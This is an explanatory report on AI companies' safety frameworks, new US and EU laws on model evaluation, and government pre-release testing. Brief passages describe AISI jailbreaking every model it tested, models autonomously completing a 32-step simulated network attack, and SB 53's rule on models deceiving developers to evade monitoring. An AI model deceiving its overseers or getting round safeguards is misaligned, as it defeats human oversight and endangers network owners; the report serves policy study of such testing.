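The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers practice. For its summer edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had published no framework. Reviewers complained that thresholds were rarely quantitative and that OpenAI's leadership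 could override its own Safety Advisory Group.

The two assessments agree on the leaders and many of the weaknesses, but they are not fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the section on frameworks, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. Both assessments also rely heavily on what companies choose to publish.

### Quick to adopt, quick to rewrite

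Companies can change a voluntary policy as quickly as they can adopt one, within months. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests, and the final framework in August omitted those thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI development, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version kept "substantially" but dropped the number. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They allow that some may reflect learning, but without an explanation outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitments.

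Anthropic made the most consequential change and explained it at length. It had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment after 29 months.

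Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the "science of model evaluation isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers." The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its case. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections that Anthropic had planned for later levels. As an example, the company cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and thinks that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

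Williams and Freund describe two further arguments in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. The first is that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead. The second is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean very expensive protections or a pause.

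The argument from evaluation science doesn't justify the change by itself. Anthropic had responded to the same kind of ambiguity in May 2025 by adding protections. The difference was the burden of responding, because Anthropic could manage ASL-3 but might not be able to manage what came next. A company will act on an inconclusive test if the response is easy, but it would want much stronger evidence than current evaluations supply to justify stopping work on its most valuable product.

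Anthropic was having similar trouble with a second threshold. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule this out confidently. If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. The new version also removed the requirement to make that case, though Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

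The policy now replaces the old commitments with a distinction between what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep the ASL-3 protections, publish a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, and issue a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports explain how a model's protections relate to its capabilities and why the company decided to proceed. Review by outside experts is required only in certain circumstances.

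Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively but came to a more positive view. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the old policy contained an escape clause. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The 2024 version also let it do so if a rival was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. On balance, they preferred honesty about such limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the new reports, particularly because these can cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

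They still objected that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny. They added that if Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable in a report and then defends the release, this will not have the same effect as a pause. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

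The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have also weakened or voided pledges to pause. The reviewers wanted an unconditional commitment, but Anthropic's had been conditional from the start, so the rewrite took away less than the headlines suggested. It did change the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future protections that it could lower if rivals lagged behind, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

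The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) runs to version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, the ninth version in less than three years. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI has also both tightened and loosened its rules. Its first framework ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, after the April 2025 revision, the company would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. According to The Decoder, the change must also not increase the overall level of risk. OpenAI would presumably judge that itself.

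The wording of the revised framework later caused a dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach High for cyber capabilities, and safety experts accused the company of omitting protections against misalignment that the framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that these applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it had not shown. A better test won't resolve this kind of disagreement between specialists and a developer over what a rule requires after a model has crossed the threshold.

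The next round of changes came after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced stricter isolation for test environments and broader monitoring during training and evaluation. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company had also paused some training for two weeks.

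OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the work a rewrite. The old framework had already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, the level that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September. But OpenAI's closest monitoring had not covered every training run or evaluation in which a model could use tools. How much protection the tests themselves needed became clear only after a break-in and a test result.

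In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for the research, internal use and public release stages. The same week, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This brings in outside judgement, which SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute had found lacking, though OpenAI chose the assessors.

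Companies may find it harder to rewrite their commitments where laws now require a framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document for their legal obligations, so each company's voluntary policy can change at a different speed from its binding one.

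## What do laws now require of evaluations?

The European Union's AI Act directly requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models. California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, so whether a company in those states has to run a particular test, or respond to a bad result, depends mostly on what it has promised there.

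| Law | Passed | In force | Must developers run evaluations? | Must they disclose them? | Must outsiders check? | Must developers act on results? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | June 2024 | August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Yes | Yes, to the Commission | For most new models, under the Code of Practice | Yes, by mitigating systemic risks | European Commission |
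| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | If their framework provides for it | Yes, publicly, in summary | No | If their framework provides for it | State Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | December 19, 2025; rewritten March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | If their framework provides for it | Yes, publicly, in summary | No | If their framework provides for it | State Attorney General and a new state office |
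| Illinois SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | If their framework provides for it | Yes, publicly, in summary | Yes, a yearly compliance audit | If their framework provides for it | State Attorney General |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | September 9, 2026 | Criteria for verifiers due by January 1, 2028 | No | No | No, outside checks are voluntary | No | A state agency oversees the verifiers |

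### Europe's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they could cause harm that affects the EU as a whole. In practice it applies to companies that have used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model offered in the EU, unless the European Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. These companies have to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They also have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a developer that tested its model but ignored the results would be breaking the law.

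The Act leaves the details of a good evaluation to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the developers that signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

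The Code's standards for evaluators are fairly demanding. Evaluators should be able to see a model's written reasoning and internal activations and test a version with few safeguards, where this is appropriate and secure. They also need enough staff and computing power. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release, which by AISI's estimates is enough for its middle tier of testing but might be too short for an uplift trial.

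Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, except for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. That exemption is sensible for minor updates, but it means external testing can depend on the developer's own assessment of the model.

The Code also connects evaluation results to decisions. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, and they commit to continue developing or releasing the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, they have to strengthen the protections or withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. Each company sets its own criteria but has to justify them to the AI Office.

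Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If its evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets it order the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or order its recall. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A test result can therefore lead to a legal order, which goes further than any of the American laws, though the Commission may choose not to issue one.

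### California makes companies' promises binding

The main duties in SB 53 apply to "large frontier developers". According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these are companies that have begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, assessing models against them, applying mitigations based on the results and using third parties.

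The law does not specify any test that developers must run. It leaves the methods, the thresholds and the response to the company. Kodama and Chen summarise it as requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks, which describes its purpose fairly but is stronger than its wording.

The disclosure rules are more concrete. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. A developer below the revenue line has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and doesn't have to disclose any test results, even if its model is very capable.

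A large developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the maximum under the EU Act is 3%, or $300 million. False statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, so a company that underestimated a model because of weak elicitation would probably not be liable.

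Under SB 53, developers can also loosen the thresholds in their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Google DeepMind could still have dropped the number from its threshold for AI research under this rule, but it would probably have had to give a reason, which is an improvement.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it could be to punish a breach. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. He would have to convince a court that OpenAI had misread its own framework, and that this framework, not OpenAI's separate legal document, was the binding one.

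The Attorney General would first need to find out about the breach. SB 53 gives the state no power to inspect a developer or rerun its tests, so evidence would have to come from published documents, incident reports or employees. The law forbids retaliation against employees who report a serious danger or a violation, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That should cover many of the people who run a company's evaluations, who may be the Attorney General's best source.

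### How the California law became weaker

California's legislature had passed a stronger bill in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, and barred them from releasing it if the risk was unreasonable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". In other words, he wanted better measurement of AI before imposing these requirements.

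Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 was meant to put into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

The legislature removed much of the bill's verification before passing it. A committee of the California State Assembly had added a requirement for annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the duty to publish assessments of internal use.

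*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (November 2026), reviewed the approach a little over a year after SB 53 passed. It describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy, so its value depends heavily on whether later legislators use that evidence.

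Singer and colleagues treat basic questions of implementation as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also think California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. They credit the state's law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, which is one of its clearer effects so far.

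They see the "trust but verify" approach as a way for government bodies to verify what companies claim. But *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls "mere transparency" insufficient. The statute mostly supports the critics, because it requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but doesn't require anyone to check an evaluation.

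The Carnegie report is also largely a guide by people who know the law well but are sympathetic to the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, co-led Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

### New York drops its ban on dangerous releases

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the original version prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A sufficiently bad test result could therefore have made a release illegal. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the original version also allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million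 for repeat violations.

That version never took effect. Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed a replacement closely modelled on SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes her objection that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

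She had a point, because the law did not define an unreasonable risk, and Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" shows that even a careful developer may be able to prove little about one. Better evaluations would have made the ban easier to defend. But the legislature could also have told developers what to do when tests are inconclusive, much as Anthropic decided for itself when it adopted the ASL-3 protections.

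Under the replacement, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, a large developer still may not develop or deploy a frontier model in the state without meeting one condition, but that condition is administrative. The developer must have filed a statement of its addresses, owners and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The maximum penalty for breaking the main duties is now $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

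New York is stricter than California in some respects. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It may require developers to publish more, so it could eventually ask for the details that outsiders need to judge an evaluation, such as how hard testers tried to draw out the model's capabilities. California's legislature removed a similar power from SB 53.

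### Who checks the tests?

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It will require annual audits of developers with revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the auditor would see unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks. The auditor would also explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would then publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. In that version, the duty to have a framework also starts only in 2028.

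This audit checks compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to repeat a capability evaluation or judge whether a threshold is sensible. A developer could set a very high threshold, test against it as promised and pass. The audit would still catch some important failures. An auditor with access to the records could find out if a company had promised full elicitation and skipped it, as Anthropic once did with basic techniques.

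The Illinois bill lets developers choose their auditor, whereas Apollo Research had wanted regulators to choose. The bill forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and bans payments that depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Developers also influenced the bill's terms. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, from the local radio station Rewind 93.5, reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets.

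California is trying to build a supply of competent AI assessors without requiring anyone to hire them. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and explain the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending organizations that break standards or have conflicts of interest. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a separate state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency.

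SB 813 expressly allows developers to release a model without an audit. But it gives them a modest reason to get one, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

A proposed federal law would require more of the verifiers. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a bill text dated July 22, would have licensed organisations assess the adequacy of a very large developer's framework, as well as its governance and risk monitoring. Such an assessor could criticise a threshold for being too high, a problem an Illinois auditor can ignore.

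### What evaluation research contributed

The best evidence that voluntary frameworks influenced the law is in SB 53. In the bill's opening findings, California's legislature wrote that the major developers had established frontier AI frameworks as an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough. New York's legislature repeated the finding almost word for word. The idea of such frameworks, which METR traces to ARC Evals, went from Anthropic's voluntary policy to a state law in about two years.

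Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws share one regulatory template. New York started from a different bill and moved towards California's. The laws are therefore not independent evidence that legislators found evaluations persuasive.

In Europe, two evaluation researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, helped lead the working groups that wrote the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. Both had co-written Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 paper. The Code's standards on outside access and measurable capability tiers closely follow what evaluation researchers had been asking for. Bengio is one of the world's best-known AI researchers and might have had a similar role without the paper, but his and Anderljung's involvement gave the field's ideas a direct route into the text.

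Other similarities are weaker evidence that the drafters borrowed from evaluators. SB 53 allows for "multiple-tiered thresholds", which resemble Anthropic's safety levels. It also excludes risks from information that is already available elsewhere in much the same form, and evaluators similarly measure uplift against what people could do without the model. But tiers and baselines are common in other kinds of regulation too.

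Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The law makes an exception for deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exception, companies might have avoided propensity evaluations for fear of having to report their own experiments. The drafters evidently understood this kind of test, but the law doesn't identify who explained it to them.

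Evaluators also needed allies. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. Evaluation research gave such groups something specific to ask for, and companies already running evaluations had less reason to object. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the common state template as the basis for a de facto national standard.

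### The federal reporting rule that disappeared

Federal policy covered evaluations before any of these state laws did. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government how they protected the models' weights and to report the results of relevant red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

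The order did not require companies to run such tests or let officials block a release. Its main benefit was sending results to a government whose classified knowledge of weapons let it interpret a worrying biology result better than most outsiders could. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

An executive order was the fastest way to adopt a reporting duty because Congress did not have to vote on it, but for the same reason the next president could end it alone. All three state laws still use the order's figure of 10^26 operations. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, especially as SB 1047 had used the same figure after the order and before these laws. California's confidential summaries of internal use restore some of the lost reporting, but they go to a state emergency office.

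The state laws are harder to repeal, but the federal government could still weaken them. IAPP reports that shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the White House issued an order intended to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak national standard could replace California's requirements without the state legislature amending the law.

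### What a bad result would trigger

Suppose a developer finds, a week before release, that its new model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon. In the EU, the developer would have to reduce the risk, and under the Code it could not release the model until it judged the remaining risk acceptable. If the Commission disagreed after its own evaluation, it could order further protections or restrict the model.

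In California, the developer would have to follow its framework. If the developer had promised in the framework to delay release until certain filters worked, releasing the model before then would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If it had promised only to "consider appropriate mitigations", it could consider them, publish a summary of the test and release the model anyway. New York's office could press for a clearer framework, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor could report that the developer had broken a promise, probably some months after the release.

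The state laws can therefore require a company to reduce risk based on a measurement, but only if the company has already committed to a specific response. They also make specific commitments riskier for companies, because a vague promise is harder to break.

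## How do governments test models themselves?

AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing offices, rely on developers to volunteer access to new models, and neither office can stop a release if the results are bad. Their main advantage over private evaluators is that they can use classified knowledge.

### Two institutes

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that critics argued the institute might slow innovation or duplicate companies' own work. By May 2024, the institute had recruited over 30 technical researchers and opened an office in San Francisco, according to techUK's *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). It had also released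 Inspect, free software that anyone can use to run evaluations.

The Biden administration set up an American institute in the Commerce Department. It started in 2024 alongside a consortium of about 200 outside organisations, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name in 2025, when it became CAISI. In 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI.

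CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press report. That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million. The gap is odd, since most of the models both institutes test come from American companies.

### How a pre-deployment test runs

AISI concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It accepts that this could miss other dangerous systems.

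Staff do most of the work before they receive the model. They design, review and approve the experiments, and even draft the report, leaving gaps for the results. The AI Security Institute compares this to preregistration, the scientific practice of publishing a plan before collecting data. Preparing early saves time when a release is close, and makes it harder for testers to choose a flattering or alarming measure after seeing the scores. They settle the prompts and tools later, because these have to suit the model.

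AISI wants access to both the version of the model that customers will get and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Testers use the helpful-only version to find out what the model can do. They test the customer version with its filters on and off to find out how well the safeguards work. If the helpful-only version can guide someone through a dangerous procedure and the customer version can't, public safety depends on those safeguards. AISI also asks to train the model further and to talk regularly with the developer's engineers, who know best how to get good results from it.

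AISI and the developer both have secrets to protect. AISI wants guarantees that the developer won't log its tests, since a developer that saw the questions could prepare its next model for them. The developer doesn't want news of an unreleased product to leak, so AISI gives each main company and each test exercise a code name and shares information only with people who need it.

When automated results are worrying enough, experts test the model in two ways. In one, they take a specified scenario, such as a particular crime, and see whether the model helps with each step. In the other, they give the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. They usually run each scenario only once, so luck can affect the conclusion.

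A company about to launch a model may not want to wait for the slower tests. AISI has therefore considered doing most of its testing on an earlier version that closely resembles the final one, but it has said that defining "closely" is an open scientific question. The final version could also have abilities that the earlier one lacked.

AISI reports its findings to the developer before a model's release so the company can fix weaknesses. The public sees fewer of these findings, and usually later. In December 2025 AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers still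 found some way past the protections of every system they tested.

CAISI's tests worked similarly. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, developers often supplied models with reduced or missing safeguards. Specialists from other parts of government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

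### The 32-step attack

A capture-the-flag exercise mostly tests one skill at a time, while a real intruder has to combine many. In 2026 AISI reported results from a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. The model works through the steps on its own, and AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

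Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished it in two of ten.

These figures don't show that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two successes with about 3% to 56%. But a model doesn't need to succeed often to be useful to an attacker. If the true rate were 30%, an attacker who could try five times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

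The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms had no consequences. On a well-defended network, the first failed attempt might alert the staff and spoil the other four. The test is therefore good evidence about poorly defended networks, of which there are many, and much weaker evidence about the networks of a bank or an intelligence agency.

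The December 2025 report had already shown that models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%, and that a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time. The length of some cyber tasks that models could do without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. The British government therefore knew that models were improving quickly at separate tasks, but not when one would be able to combine them into a complete attack.

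Scores on separate tasks are a poor guide to whether a model can complete a whole attack. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its attempts, while one that is right 96% of the time will finish about 27%. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry, but a modest improvement on individual tasks can still greatly increase how often a model completes the attack. By testing the complete attack, AISI found that a model could already carry it out. The GPT-5.5 result showed that the ability wasn't confined to one company, so restricting access to a single model could only help temporarily.

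### American testing moves towards the security agencies

The American institute reached its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. The agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release. But they didn't provide for publishing the tests or cover all the leading developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

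CAISI filled some of the second gap on May 5, 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Six days later the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. The White House had told CAISI to take it down while officials completed an executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

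President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the testing scheme has three main parts:

- Officials develop classified benchmarks of cyber capability and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the defence of sensitive government systems, decides which models qualify.
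- Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

Biden's 2023 order required developers to report test results, while Trump's asks them for the models so that the government can run its own tests. Developers may refuse, and Trump's order rules out using the relevant section to create a compulsory licence for new models.

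The order's scheme also deals only with cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as covered. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The Congressional Research Service identified other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing funds, so it isn't clear who will pay for all the new work. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models would also be an attractive target for hackers.

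Officials had until August 1 to complete the framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, quotes a White House official confirming that they had met the deadline and were discussing next steps. Outsiders know little about the framework's contents. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

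CAISI became more secretive too. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. It continued to test models internally. Some officials were annoyed because they thought CAISI was already doing the work that the order gave to a new group. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities.

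In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The centre did help write guidance on AI incidents in October.

Keeping some tests secret makes sense because developers can't train a model to pass questions they have never seen, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. But AISI reported the 32-step result without publishing instructions for the attack. Without comparable reports from CAISI, outside researchers cannot easily check its methods, and state regulators lose one of the few independent sources they could compare with a company's claims.

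The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April, days after a former Anthropic researcher started as director, the White House asked him to resign. His replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of CAISSI's parent institute as acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed The Information's account of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

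Critics told the Associated Press that this could politicise the centre's work and let officials alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The centre has $10 million a year and no permanent head, so it would benefit from a powerful ally, but its findings would then be harder to trust when they suited the White House.

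### Who checks the NSA?

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the order for giving the director of the NSA authority over both the standard for a covered model and the decision on whether a particular model meets it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process can catch the mistake. The order also gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that is turned away can't tell whether the decision was fair.

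Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government. They already have secure facilities and relevant experience, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent institute, to publish criteria for trusted partners.

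This would be an improvement, mainly because a second group of experts could find technical errors without making the benchmarks public. It would provide less independence from the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, and the proposed assessors work under contracts with the same department. They would have no reason to please OpenAI, but they might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was poor. Another review would also take time, and the government has at most 30 days with a model before its release to trusted partners.

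The administration is also relying on companies to arrange some checks themselves. Under a voluntary accord signed in September 2026, leading developers promised to set up internal controls and work with independent auditors. They have since committed to hiring the auditors by the end of the year, and an oversight committee should meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech news report. These audits could complement government tests, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, which is the weakness that worried Apollo Research.

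### Britain depends on American permission

AISI has the larger budget, but it can test only what developers agree to share. In September 2026 Politico reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which AISI confirmed that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it was released. The letter didn't confirm the reported request.

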